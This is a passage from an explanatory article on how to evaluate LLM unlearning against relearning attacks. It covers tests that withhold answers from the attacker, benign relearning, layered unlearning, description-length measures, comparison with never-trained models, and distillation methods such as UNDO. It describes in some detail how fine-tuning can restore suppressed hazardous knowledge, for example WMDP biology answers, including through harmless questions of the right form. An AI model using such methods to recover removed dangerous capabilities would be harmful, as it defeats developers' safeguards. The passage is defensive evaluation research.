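An image of a cat with slightly altered pixels still shows a cat, so a classifier that changes its answer is wrong. A relearning attack changes the model itself, and the model may have learned something new. If a model that was never trained on virology passes a virology exam after training on virology papers, that doesn't mean it was flawed beforehand.

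Other evidence can sometimes indicate whether fine-tuning recovered the knowledge or taught it again. Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the TAR model on its retain set, and most of its accuracy on WMDP-Bio came back. The retain set shouldn't have taught the model the hazardous biology, so the knowledge was probably still in the weights. If they had fine-tuned it only on the forget set, the model could have gained the same accuracy by learning the biology from that data.

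Labels for attacked images aren't completely reliable either. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a small study in which people scored about 90% on attacked CIFAR-10 images. The errors came from the roughly 10% of images that no longer fitted their original label. Researchers can find such images by showing them to people, but nobody can look at a relearned model and see where its knowledge came from.

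People come close to being the robust classifier that researchers want, so such a classifier can exist, although people in a hurry do fall for some adversarial examples. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls the gap between people and machines "astonishingly large", since attackers can often reduce a classifier that beats people on ordinary images to random guessing. Building a machine that matches people may be extremely hard. The 2024 study estimates that doing so on CIFAR-10 with current methods would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced chips. Even so, a robust classifier is possible, whereas an unteachable open-weight model is not, because an attacker can always retrain it from scratch. People aren't unteachable either, since a person who knows no biology can take a course in it.

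### What the limit stands for

A limit of 8 on the change to each colour value has a meaning independent of the attack, because it keeps the picture looking the same. Fan and colleagues' limit on weight changes, $\rho = 0.01$, has no such meaning. They chose it because it worked, whereas a limit of 0.001 gave little protection and one of 0.1 interfered with unlearning.

The limit is also far smaller than the changes that attackers make. Zephyr-7B has about 7 billion weights. If a change of total length 0.01 is spread evenly over them, each weight moves by

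$$\frac{0.01}{\sqrt{7\times10^{9}}} \approx 1.2\times10^{-7}.$$

The first step of Adam, a common training algorithm, moves most weights by roughly the learning rate. At a rate of $2\times10^{-5}$, which Qi and colleagues used in their tests of TAR, that step would have a total length of about 1.7 for a model of this size. One step of ordinary fine-tuning would therefore exceed the limit by a factor of more than a hundred. SAM helped anyway, so its benefit must come from the shape of the loss beyond the limit, where the objective gives no guarantee.

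A larger $\rho$ wouldn't solve this. No particular distance separates weight changes that bring out old knowledge from those that add new knowledge, and rescaling the weights can change the distance without changing what the model does. A limit of 5,000 training steps has the same problem, since it doesn't establish how long the model should remain ignorant.

### Other sources and copies

Someone who wants to fool a particular face-recognition system has to attack that system, but someone who wants hazardous knowledge may be able to get it from a textbook or another model instead of the unlearned one. If so, making the knowledge very hard to recover from the unlearned model protects nobody.

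Image attackers often have easier options too. Gilmer and colleagues discuss a popular scenario in which an attacker subtly marks a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Knocking the sign over is easier, takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. But the car's designers can and should prepare for missing signs, whereas an open-weight developer can do nothing about what attackers can find in a library.

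Copying also matters more for open weights than for adversarial examples. In Xuan and Li's tests, each change is specific to one input and one model. Some attacks on classifiers work on many models, but a robust accuracy of 44% still means that the classifier labeled 44 of 100 images correctly under the attacks tried. Once one skilled person uploads relearned weights, everyone else only has to download them. The relevant measure is therefore the resources the most capable person willing to share the result would need for recovery. An average over attackers or attacks would hide this.

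### Doubts about the image standard

A defender of the comparison could reply that the image limit was never that well founded. Gilmer and colleagues argued this in 2018 after reviewing more than fifty papers that used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real product whose attackers would need a change that people can't see, and found no convincing example. People who illegally stream boxing matches, for instance, crop the picture or film it off a television screen, and their viewers tolerate the visible changes.

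The usual mathematical limits also match human perception poorly. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but it changes many pixel values by a lot. Two images can be at the same mathematical distance from an original even if one looks almost identical to it and the other looks very different.

Defences that did well within the limit could also fail just outside it. Gilmer and colleagues tested the leading defence for images of handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within the limit. When they changed only the background and left the digit clearly readable, the defence's accuracy fell to 0%. They typically needed only six tries to find a random line across the image that caused an error. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the 2018 paper, had helped to introduce the small-change problem, intending it as a toy problem whose solution would carry over to others, but the paper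 concludes that this didn't happen.

Goodfellow's co-authors argue that a defence which makes more errors on ordinary images should count as less secure. Goodfellow disagrees. He thinks security depends on how easily attackers can find and repeat errors, and that developers should weigh errors on ordinary images against errors under attack by how often they expect an attack. By the paper's calculation, one defence is worthwhile only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. This weighing suits a classifier that handles millions of separate images, but it suits open weights much less, because a single relearned copy can serve everyone.

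The reply is partly right. The limit on image changes describes real attackers poorly, as a limit on training steps often does, and in both fields a security claim should begin with a realistic account of who is attacking and what they want. But Gilmer and colleagues mostly object that the image limit leaves out attacks. Within that limit, an altered picture of a cat nearly always still shows a cat, so misclassifying it is an error even if no real attacker would bother to cause it. A limit on relearning steps can also leave out an easy attack that nobody has tried, but it can in addition count a model as failing because it learned what its attacker taught it.

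Unlearning research can therefore use the methods of attack research almost unchanged, including repeated runs, attacks fitted to the defence and reports of the worst result, but not its pass mark. *Position* (2025) argues that the problems studied in attacks on language models are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than those involving small changes to images. For unlearning, much of this lack of definition concerns where recovered knowledge came from. A relearning attack on the forget set can't reveal that, because the attacker's data contain the answers being tested.

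## Tests that withhold the answers from the attacker

An evaluator can separate elicitation from teaching by giving the attacker only data that reveal nothing about the tested facts. Training on such data can't teach those facts, so any that come back must have been in the weights already. Under this restriction, an open-weight model can again meet the standard that nothing comes back, since the attacker couldn't recover facts from a model that never learned them.

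### Splitting the facts in two

Deeb and Roger built a test on this idea in 2024, starting from a strict definition of removal. Take a fact that nobody could guess from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948. Now imagine a world in which it was 1949, and in which a developer trained a model and then unlearned the date in the same way. If unlearning really removes the fact, the models from the two worlds differ only through the randomness of training, and nobody could tell from the weights which world a model came from. In information theory, this means that the unlearned weights $U(\theta)$ and the answer $Y$ have no mutual information:

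$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0.$$

Calculating this for a large model isn't feasible, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that give no clues about one another.
2. Divide them at random into a set $T$, which the attacker receives, and a set $V$, which the attacker never sees.
3. Unlearn both sets.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on $T$.
5. Measure its accuracy on $V$.

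The attack relies on unlearning having affected $T$ and $V$ in the same way. If unlearning only made the model bad at answering questions of this kind, then training on the answers in $T$ should also restore its ability to answer the questions in $V$. If unlearning removed the facts in $V$ from the model, training on $T$ cannot recover them.

The researchers ran the test on Llama 3 8B with four collections of facts, each with 628 questions in $T$ and 157 in $V$. One collection, Years, contains questions about when 20th-century events happened. Another comes from WMDP, and a third from MMLU subjects that overlap little. The fourth, Random Birthdays, consists of random birth years for invented people, so the researchers first had to teach it to the model by fine-tuning. They used plain sentences for unlearning but four-option questions for the attack and the test, so a method couldn't pass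 by blocking a single format. For each attack, they tried six learning rates and kept the best result.

The unlearning methods were gradient difference, training on wrong answers, and RMU, the method by Li and colleagues that disturbs the model's internal activity on hazardous text. Deeb and Roger scored each one by its *recovery rate*:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after the attack}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after the same attack}}.$$

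For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method when unlearning reduced the model's accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%. Even RMU strong enough to lower accuracy on retained material to 25% did not stop the attack from restoring high accuracy on Years.

The recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because blind guessing doesn't score zero. Suppose the original model scores 70% and guessing scores 25%. A recovery rate of 88% then means a score of about 62%, so most of the knowledge still came back, roughly 37 of the 45 points above guessing, or 81%.

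The results differed on Random Birthdays, where the recovery rate was high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. A rate that low would be close to guessing if the original model knew nearly all the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does, which would make them easier to remove. They therefore warn that a method that works on facts taught by fine-tuning may not work on facts learned in pretraining.

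### Newer methods under the same test

The 88% figure is for methods from 2024. In May 2026, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* reported the same kind of test on Llama-3.1-8B, with 80% of the facts in $T$ and 20% in $V$. RMU failed again, but with a combination of newer techniques, accuracy stayed close to random guessing. The table gives accuracy before and after the attack.

| Questions | Original model | RMU | Newer combination |
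|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cybersecurity | 58% | 29%, then 55% | 26%, then 32% |
| WMDP biology | 64% | 27%, then 50% | 23%, then 26% |
| Years | 68% | 33%, then 64% | 26%, then 31% |

The newer combination also did less damage than RMU. The model's MMLU score was 65% before unlearning, 64% or 65% after the newer combination, and between 46% and 57% after RMU.

The improved technique changes what the forgotten texts don't have in common. While a model reads a text, its internal activity is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Across the forget set, most of the variation in these points lies along a few dominant directions. Ordinary unlearning mainly changes the activity along those directions, and because the texts share them, training on some of the texts reverses the change for the rest. The new technique filters out the dominant directions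 when it computes the unlearning loss, so the changes shift to minor directions.

A simplified mathematical model of training predicts how much of the change along direction $k$ an attack of $t$ steps will reverse:

$$r_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\, t},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction and $c$ is a constant. If the attack reverses 95% of the change along one direction, it reverses only about 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

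So some methods now hold up well against this attack. But the formula describes how slowly training on $T$ undoes a change, and a change can be slow to undo even if it removed no knowledge.

### Recovery from harmless data

An evaluator can go further and withhold the whole forget set. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues did this in *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025) with image classifiers that had unlearned particular training images. After unlearning, the classifiers labelled about 50% of those images correctly. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone raised this to nearly 100% for a wide variety of unlearning methods.

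A classifier can correctly label an image it has never seen if it has seen others of the same class. That could explain the 50%, and extra training on retained images might explain some of the rise. To check, the researchers ran the same test on a classifier retrained without the forgotten images, and its accuracy on them stayed at 50%. The retained images hadn't taught the missing labels, so the unlearned classifiers must still have held information about the images they were supposed to have forgotten.

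Siddiqui and colleagues could predict a method's resistance from the distance between the original and unlearned weights, and from whether the two models are linearly connected, meaning that blends of their weights also work well. They used these two properties to design more resistant methods.

*Benign relearning* is when a language model recovers forgotten material after training on harmless data. Results on an earlier benchmark, BLUR, suggested that it works best when the harmless data are on the same topic as the forgotten material. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that the more closely related data in BLUR had also received more training steps. Most of the advantage disappeared when the number of steps was equal. On a test about Harry Potter, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

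Another experiment tested whether the form of the attacker's training questions mattered more than their topic. The model had learned about 200 invented authors and then unlearned ten of them. The test questions gave an author's birthplace and date of birth and asked for the full name. One attack trained on other questions about the same authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. Another trained on name questions about different authors, whom the model was meant to remember.

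The questions about different authors restored far more names, even though only the questions about the forgotten authors contained those names. After 50 steps of one unlearning method, questions about the forgotten authors brought back nothing, while name questions about other people restored forgotten names within a few steps.

Yoon and colleagues attribute this to which words unlearning suppresses. Nearly all the answers begin with a stock phrase like "The full name of the author is", and unlearning raised the model's prediction error on that phrase more than on the name itself. Training on other authors brings the phrase back, and the model then produces the name. When the researchers first paraphrased the forget set in many ways, unlearning suppressed the names more directly, and the same attack recovered none of them after 50 steps of unlearning.

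An attacker without hazardous texts may therefore need only harmless questions of the right form. An evaluator who tried only the questions about the forgotten authors would wrongly conclude that the model no longer retained the names.

### When a fact returns without having been hidden

All these inferences assume that the attacker's data contain no information about the tested facts, which is hard to ensure. For example, Years includes Juan Carlos I becoming king of Spain in 1975. He took the throne two days after Francisco Franco died, so a model that learns or retains the year of Franco's death can infer the answer.

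WMDP has more obvious overlaps. It contains two versions of a question about a program file in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee, and groups of questions that test the same skill with different numbers. After filtering, Deeb and Roger kept only 785 of its 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions, although they say most of those they dropped were probably fine.

Even a few overlaps can change the result. The first version of Random Birthdays accidentally contained some names more than once, with different birth years, and the attack seemed to recover the unlearned information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and the attack no longer recovered most of the information after two of the three unlearning methods.

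The model can also learn test-taking tricks from the attack. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full set of WMDP biology questions. If the original model scores 65%, an unlearned model that learned only this trick would have a recovery rate of 71% without recovering any knowledge of biology. The trick couldn't account for a recovery rate of 88%, but it could make a moderate one misleading. It probably didn't affect the 2026 biology result for the newer combination, because the score after the attack was 26%, well below what the trick would give.

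The best check is to run the same attack on a model known not to have the facts. This was easy for Random Birthdays, because the people in it are invented and no model had seen them before the researchers trained it on them. The attack raised such a model's accuracy to 31% at most, against 25% for guessing, so the attack's training data revealed very little about the answers. For real history or biology, the check requires a model trained without the material, which is much harder to obtain.

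Some knowledge can't be split into independent parts. Deeb and Roger give the example of coding, where practice on some problems improves performance on others. Their test suits separate facts, but the ability to plan an experiment or find flaws in software is more like coding.

### Passing the test without removal

A model can also pass while still holding the facts. Deeb and Roger tested how easily this happens by hiding knowledge on purpose. They taught a model the random birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, so the layers that had learned the birthdays stayed the same. The model also had to keep answering correctly about other invented people, so it couldn't get every birthday wrong. Its accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and the attack quickly raised it to 83%.

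The test caught this case, but Deeb and Roger expect it to miss a model in which each fact is hidden in a different part of the network. In such a model, training on the facts in $T$ would undo only what hides those facts.

*Layered unlearning* moves in that direction. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, start from the hypothesis that ordinary unlearning creates one shared mechanism, an inhibitor, that blocks all the forgotten material, so that relearning any part of the material disables it for everything. Their method divides the forget set into blocks, for example $A$, $B$ and $C$, and unlearns in stages:

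1. Unlearn $A$ while retaining $B$ and $C$.
2. Unlearn $A$ and $B$ while retaining $C$.
3. Unlearn all three.

The first stage has to create an inhibitor for $A$ alone, because the model must still answer questions from $B$ and $C$. Later stages add inhibitors that cover more blocks. An attacker who relearns $C$ disables the inhibitor from the last stage, but the earlier ones still block $A$. Relearning $A$, however, disables all of them.

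The test used Zephyr-7B and WMDP, with RMU for each stage. The attacker trained on either quiz questions or raw text about the same material.

| Attacker relearns | Tested block | Attack data | Ordinary RMU | Layered RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $C$ | $A$ | Quiz questions | 43% | 26% |
| $C$ | $A$ | Raw text | 50% | 36% |
| $A$ | $C$ | Quiz questions | 45% | 50% |
| $A$ | $C$ | Raw text | 49% | 54% |

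An evaluator who gave the attacker quiz questions from $C$ and tested $A$ would see 26% accuracy, close to chance, and might conclude that layered unlearning had removed the knowledge. But raw text from $C$ raised accuracy on $A$ to 36%, and raw text from $B$ raised it to 44%. Some of this gain could be teaching, because raw text covers more ground than a quiz and may mention facts from other blocks. However, layered RMU also protected $C$ no better than ordinary RMU did against an attacker who had $A$. The inhibitor explanation predicts that protection would work in only one direction, which would not be expected if the knowledge had been removed.

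Qian and colleagues note that the number of possible attacks of this kind grows quickly. With $k$ blocks, an attacker could hold any of $2^k-2$ combinations, which is 6 for three blocks and 1,022 for ten. A random split like Deeb and Roger's would be a harder test of layered unlearning than a split along the blocks, because $T$ would contain some facts from $A$, and training on $T$ should disable every inhibitor.

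The newer combination from 2026 passed a test in which $T$ and $V$ were separate, but its design raises a similar doubt. It concentrates the changes in directions that the forgotten texts don't share, and relearning some facts does little to reverse changes that are specific to others. Low accuracy on $V$ after training on $T$ could therefore mean either that the method destroys each fact individually or that it blocks each one individually.

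### Counting the information an attack supplies

Keeping all the answers out of the attacker's data is often impractical. Evaluators can instead measure how much information the attack supplies and compare it with how much the model gains. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a measure for fine-tuning, to distinguish elicitation from teaching.

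Suppose Alice has a list of questions with answers, and Bob has only the questions. Both have the same model and will train it in the same way. Alice sends Bob the first answer in a code based on the model's predictions, which gives likely answers short codes. If the model assigns the correct answer a probability of $p$, sending it takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so an answer with a probability of one in four takes 2 bits and one the model is sure of takes almost none. Both then train on that answer, and Alice sends the next one using the updated model. The *excess description length* (EDL) is the total length of her messages minus what the final model would need for the same number of new questions:

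$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) \;-\; n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*).$$

Here $\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i)$ is the number of bits needed to send answer $y_i$ to question $x_i$ before the model has trained on that pair, $\theta^*$ is the final model, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the average number of bits needed to send the answer to a new question using $\theta^*$.

One of the toy models uses random labels. Suppose a coin flip decided the answer to each of 100 yes-or-no questions. The model can't predict the answers, so Alice sends 100 bits. The answers to new questions are coin flips too, so the final model still needs 1 bit for each, provided training hasn't made it overconfident. The EDL is $100 - 100 = 0$. The model may have memorised the answers to all 100 questions, but it has learned nothing that helps it answer new ones.

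The same arithmetic applies to Deeb and Roger's test. With 100 independent four-option questions, a model that never learned the facts needs 2 bits per answer before and after training, so its EDL is $200 - 200 = 0$. If a suppressed model needs 2 bits for each of the first ten answers and, once the suppression lifts, only half a bit for each of the other 90, Alice sends $20 + 45 = 65$ bits. The final model needs 50 bits for 100 new questions, so the EDL is $65 - 50 = 15$ bits. Those 15 bits save 1.5 bits on every further answer, however many there are. Because the facts are independent, the 15 bits can't contain those answers and must have unlocked something in the weights.

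If the answers aren't independent of one another, a small EDL and a large gain don't prove that knowledge was hidden. Suppose the answers on a test are either all yes or all no, and the model starts out undecided. The first answer takes 1 bit to send and reveals all the others, although the model knew none of them beforehand. Donoway and colleagues discuss this kind of case, in which a single example removes a lot of uncertainty about the underlying rule. The EDL also depends on the training procedure, so another attacker might get a different figure from the same data.

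Prompts allow a simpler comparison. Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization Through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, ask whether the shortest prompt that makes a model produce a text is shorter than the text itself. Their *adversarial compression ratio* is

$$\text{ACR} = \frac{\text{length of the text}}{\text{length of the shortest prompt that produces it exactly}}.$$

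If a prompt of 6 tokens makes a model output a passage of 30, the ratio of passage length to prompt length is 5, and the model must have supplied most of the passage. An instruction to repeat the passage has to include it, so that prompt is longer than the passage and the ratio is below 1. The ratio therefore addresses the problem that an unlimited input can contain the answer. It can still mistake predictable text for memorised text, since a short prompt will produce the numbers from 1 to 1,000. As with other attacks, failing to find a short prompt doesn't show that none exists.

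### An attacker who has the answers

Withholding the answers is realistic when the unlearned information is a stranger's address, but less so when it is hazardous biology, because the attacker may own the textbooks. Deeb and Roger treat these as different threats. Their test measures whether information is still in the weights, while tests of relearning time measure whether someone can quickly make the model useful again.

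A model can pass a test that withholds the answers and still relearn the removed facts easily once an attacker supplies them. Suppose unlearning truly removes several hundred facts about viruses but leaves the model's knowledge of general biology and technical vocabulary intact. Training on unrelated facts would recover none of the removed ones. Given a virology textbook, however, the model might learn them very quickly because it already understands the surrounding material. A model that had never seen any biology would also pass the test, but it would need far more training to learn the same facts from the textbook.

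EDL doesn't separate these cases either if the missing facts are independent. It leaves out whatever the model only memorises, as the random labels show, but an attacker who has the answers may only want the model to memorise them. To test unlearning against this attacker, the evaluator has to put the answers back into the attack data and measure how much training the model needs to learn them.

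## Comparing recovery with a model that never learned the material

When the attacker has the answers, the number of training steps needed to recover the target knowledge means little without the same count for a never-trained model. This model went through the same training, but without the text that carries the target knowledge. Some papers call it the oracle, the gold model or the filtered model. Under the *never-trained standard*, unlearning is robust if recovering the target knowledge takes at least as much training as teaching it to the never-trained model.

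### The ratio

Let $\theta_u$ be the unlearned weights and $\theta_n$ the weights of the never-trained model. The standard requires that

$$Q_a = \frac{C_a(\theta_u)}{C_a(\theta_n)} \ge 1.$$

For example, take 60% on WMDP-Bio as the accuracy level. The original model scores 57% before any attack because it isn't used to the quiz format, so it too needs a little training to reach 60%. Suppose the fastest known attacks take this long:

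| Model | Steps to reach 60% |
|---|---|
| Original | 20 |
| Unlearned | 60 |
| Never-trained | 600 |

Unlearning tripled the number of steps needed for recovery, from 20 to 60, and a developer who reported only that increase could call the method effective. But teaching the material to the never-trained model takes 600 steps, so an attacker who starts from the unlearned weights needs only a tenth as many. The two models differ only in whether they ever saw the biology, so the unlearned model must retain something from it that makes recovery faster.

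At a ratio of 1, the unlearned weights give the attacker no head start. A ratio above 1 means that the unlearned model is harder to teach than one that never learned the material. Removal alone can't explain this, because even complete removal would only bring the ratio to 1. Either unlearning has damaged the model's general abilities, or something in the weights is slowing training down, as in the immunization methods, and an attacker may be able to undo the slowdown.

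Both counts are only upper bounds. The ratio comes out too high if testers miss a fast attack on the unlearned model, and too low if they miss a fast way to teach the never-trained model. A fair comparison therefore needs an equally thorough search on both models.

### Where the comparison comes from

The idea of comparing against a model that never learned the material comes from privacy research. The obvious way to comply with a deletion request is to retrain the model without the deleted data. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes two kinds of method that take less compute. Exact unlearning speeds up the retraining, while approximate unlearning alters the existing weights. Both aim for a model indistinguishable from the retrained one.

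Researchers were already using *relearn time*, the training needed to bring forgotten material back, to judge how much information was left. Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning*, pointed out that its scale changes with the model and the dataset, and divided it by the relearn time of a retrained model. They call the result the *Anamnesis Index*:

$$\text{AIN} = \frac{rt(M_u, M_{\text{orig}}, \alpha)}{rt(M_s, M_{\text{orig}}, \alpha)}.$$

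Here $rt$ is the number of training steps a model needs to come within $\alpha$% of the original model's accuracy on the forgotten classes. $M_u$ is the unlearned model, and $M_s$ is a model trained from scratch on the retained data only.

Chundawat and colleagues use the margin $\alpha$ because some unlearned models in their experiments regained most of their accuracy within a few steps but then took very long to close the last small gap. Counting the steps to full recovery would have made these models look as if they had forgotten well. They suggest a margin of 5% to 10%, since a wider one pushes every ratio towards 1 and a much narrower one makes the results unstable.

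One comparison applied the index to two unlearning methods for image classifiers. The first fine-tunes the existing network on artificial noise images. The second trains a new network from random weights to copy the original's answers on generated images, discarding any image that the original gives more than a 1% chance of belonging to the forgotten class. On CIFAR-10 with one class removed, the first method had an index of 0.11 and the second 0.81. The first method also cut accuracy on the other nine classes from 84% to 20%, yet its network relearned the missing class about nine times as fast as one retrained without that class.

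Some of their other results show how the ratio can mislead. For a different network on CIFAR-10, the second method had an index of 212. Chundawat and colleagues attribute such values to the retrained network reaching the target in a single pass through the data, which makes the denominator tiny. On handwritten digits, one network had an index of exactly 1 after the first method, although it still recognised 99% of the zeros it should have forgotten. Presumably both this network and the retrained one reached the target in the shortest time the test recorded. The ratio is informative only if the unlearned model has lost the knowledge at release and the never-trained model takes long enough to learn it.

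Chundawat and colleagues also consider an index far above 1 a fault, because it may let an outsider detect that unlearning took place, which matters for privacy. But a developer who wants to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model has no reason to hide the unlearning, so for that purpose the never-trained standard sets only a lower limit.

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) made a similar comparison in *Self-Destructing Models*, a paper on preventing misuse. They wanted to make harmful fine-tuning so difficult that an attacker "would rather start from scratch" than use the released model. A defender could do this by making the attacker collect more data or by making training converge more slowly. Their method simulates the attacker's fine-tuning while it trains the model. In a small experiment, it largely prevented a language model from learning to identify people's gender but left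 it able to classify their professions.

In *SOPHON*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) set the same target for image classifiers and image generators. Fine-tuning the protected model for a forbidden task should take about as much effort as training from scratch, or more. If it takes less effort than that but more than fine-tuning the unprotected model, they count the attacker as partly successful. They report meeting the target on seven forbidden tasks, against three fine-tuning methods and five training algorithms.

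In these two papers, "from scratch" means from random weights. For a language model, that is a much stricter standard than comparison with a model that was never trained on the hazardous biology. Such a model still knows English, chemistry and the rest of biology, all of which help it learn the missing material. If teaching it that material takes 600 steps, training from random weights might take 500,000. Even after perfect removal, relearning would take only 600 steps, and a developer who wanted it to take longer would have to make the model resist learning. The two baselines are closer for a small image classifier, which takes little compute to pretrain.

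### Why close weights are enough

If unlearning produces weights that are nearly indistinguishable from those of a model retrained without the material, no attack can do much better on the unlearned model than on the retrained one. The proof treats the weights as random because training starts from random numbers and takes the data in random order.

Let $W_u$ be the weights that training followed by unlearning produces, and $W_n$ the weights from training without the data. The distribution of $W_u$ is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-close to that of $W_n$ if, for every set $S$ of possible weights,

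$$\Pr[W_u \in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[W_n \in S] + \delta.$$

Now choose any attack and any budget, say 500 training steps, and suppose at first that the attack itself involves no chance. For each possible setting of the weights, the attack either brings the target knowledge back within 500 steps or doesn't. Let $S$ be the set of weights for which it does. The probability that the attack succeeds on the never-trained model is then $p = \Pr[W_n \in S]$, and putting this set into the definition gives

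$$\Pr[\text{attack succeeds on the unlearned model}] \le e^{\epsilon} p + \delta.$$

If the attack involves chance, for instance because it shuffles its training data, the bound holds for each order of the data and therefore for the average over all orders.

Suppose the attack succeeds on 5% of never-trained models within 500 steps, and $\delta$ is 0.001.

| $\epsilon$ | Greatest possible success rate on unlearned models |
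|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% |
| 0.1 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 13.7% |
| 3 | 100% |

When $\epsilon$ is 0.1, starting from the unlearned model barely helps the attacker, but when $\epsilon$ is 3, the formula gives slightly more than 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

The proof doesn't depend on how the attack works, so it covers changes to the learning rate, added layers and methods that nobody has invented yet. No series of test attacks could cover all of these. However, the proof assumes that the attacker has only the unlearned weights, not a copy of the original model.

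It is hard to prove that the weights are close without retraining, which gives $\epsilon = \delta = 0$ by definition. Chundawat and colleagues describe an exact method, SISA, that avoids some of the computation by splitting the training data into separate parts, so the developer retrains on only the part that contained the deleted record. For approximate unlearning, they mention a method with a certified guarantee, but only for convex problems, in which the error has a single valley. The guarantee doesn't cover neural networks, whose error has a far more complicated shape. Estimating closeness by experiment is also impractical for a language model because it would take a great many complete training runs.

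The standard also doesn't require an unlearned model's weights to be close to those of a retrained one. Chundawat and colleagues point out that networks with very different weights can behave similarly, so they compare the two models' outputs. Much of the work on language models also aims to match a retrained model's behavior.

### Identical answers, different recovery costs

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether matching outputs is enough for robust unlearning by giving unlearning the best possible target. They trained a small language model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. They trained a second model on the English alone, to serve as the target for removing Korean from the first.

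Normally, nobody has a never-trained model to copy. Lee and colleagues did, so they fine-tuned the bilingual model until its predictions matched those of the English-only model on both English and Korean text. They measured the mismatch by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i},$$

where $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next token. It is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are the same. After training it was close to zero, so a test that looked only at outputs would have found almost no difference between the models.

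Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates, and took the result of the most successful attack at each number of steps. The model that had once known Korean learned it much faster than the English-only model. The same happened in a second experiment that used multiplication and division in place of Korean, and addition and subtraction in place of English. The gap appeared at every learning rate.

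The two-weight toy model by Rosati and colleagues outputs zero for every input both when its weights are 0 and 0 and when they are 0 and 1, but ordinary training can correct only the second version. Training depends on how the output would change if the weights changed, and models with the same outputs can differ in this.

Matching the outputs of a model that never learned the material protects against an attacker who can only send prompts, because that attacker sees only outputs. It does not protect against attackers once the weights are public.

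### Copying the outputs into a new network

Lee and colleagues ran the same imitation with a third model, which started from random weights. Its outputs also became almost the same as the English-only model's, but it relearned Korean about as slowly as that model did. Training a model to imitate another's outputs is called *distillation*. Its success here depended on what the imitating network already knew, because the bilingual network kept its knowledge of Korean under the new behaviour and the random one had none.

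A developer without a never-trained model can use an ordinary unlearned model as the teacher. Lee and colleagues unlearned models with gradient difference, RMU and a method that makes predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible, then distilled each model into a network with random weights. Every new network relearned much more slowly than its teacher, and some relearned almost as slowly as the never-trained model. This fits the earlier result by Chundawat and colleagues, where the method with an index of 0.81 also copied outputs into a new network.

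The quality of the teacher affects how robust the distilled network is. In the arithmetic experiment, the RMU teacher had 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 7% on multiplication and division, while the teacher trained to maximise uncertainty had 80% and 1%. The network distilled from the RMU teacher was also less robust than the one distilled from the other teacher.

Distilling into a random network costs about as much as pretraining, so Lee and colleagues looked for a compromise, which they call UNDO. They damage the unlearned model's weights and then repair it by distillation. The damaged weights are

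$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise of the size that developers use to start training. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.5 shrinks to 0.2 and gets a little noise on top. With both at 1, nothing of the old model is left. The repair continues until the model has at least 95% of the unlearned model's performance on retained material, or until it has gone once through the pretraining data.

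The measure of UNDO's robustness is how much of the gap between the unlearned and never-trained models it closes. Suppose that after a relearning attack the unlearned model scores 80% on the forgotten skill, the never-trained model 20% and the UNDO model 35%. UNDO has then closed 45 of the 60 points, or 75% of the gap.

More damage made the model more robust but took more training to repair. For Korean, robustness rose roughly steadily with the amount of repair training, and shrinking the weights by a fifth already helped. For arithmetic, robustness improved substantially only when $\alpha$ was 0.55 or more. At the strongest settings, UNDO matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute. SAM and RepNoise, two methods designed to resist relearning, lost much of their effect as the attacks grew stronger.

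Unlearning can meet the never-trained standard in small experiments, but it takes a large fraction of the compute needed for retraining. The bigger saving may be in labelling, since UNDO needed labels for only about 0.01% of the pretraining dataset, while filtering requires sorting all of it.

The evidence for larger models is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Google's Gemma-2-2B, with $\alpha$ at 0.25, and tried seven attacks meant to recover its answers to the WMDP questions. It resisted them better than the same model with unlearning alone, but its MMLU score fell by about 5%, and some other methods offered an equally good trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. They didn't compare Gemma with a model that had never learned the material, only with other unlearned models, so we can't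 tell from the experiment how close the ratio came to 1.

### Never-trained models with billions of weights

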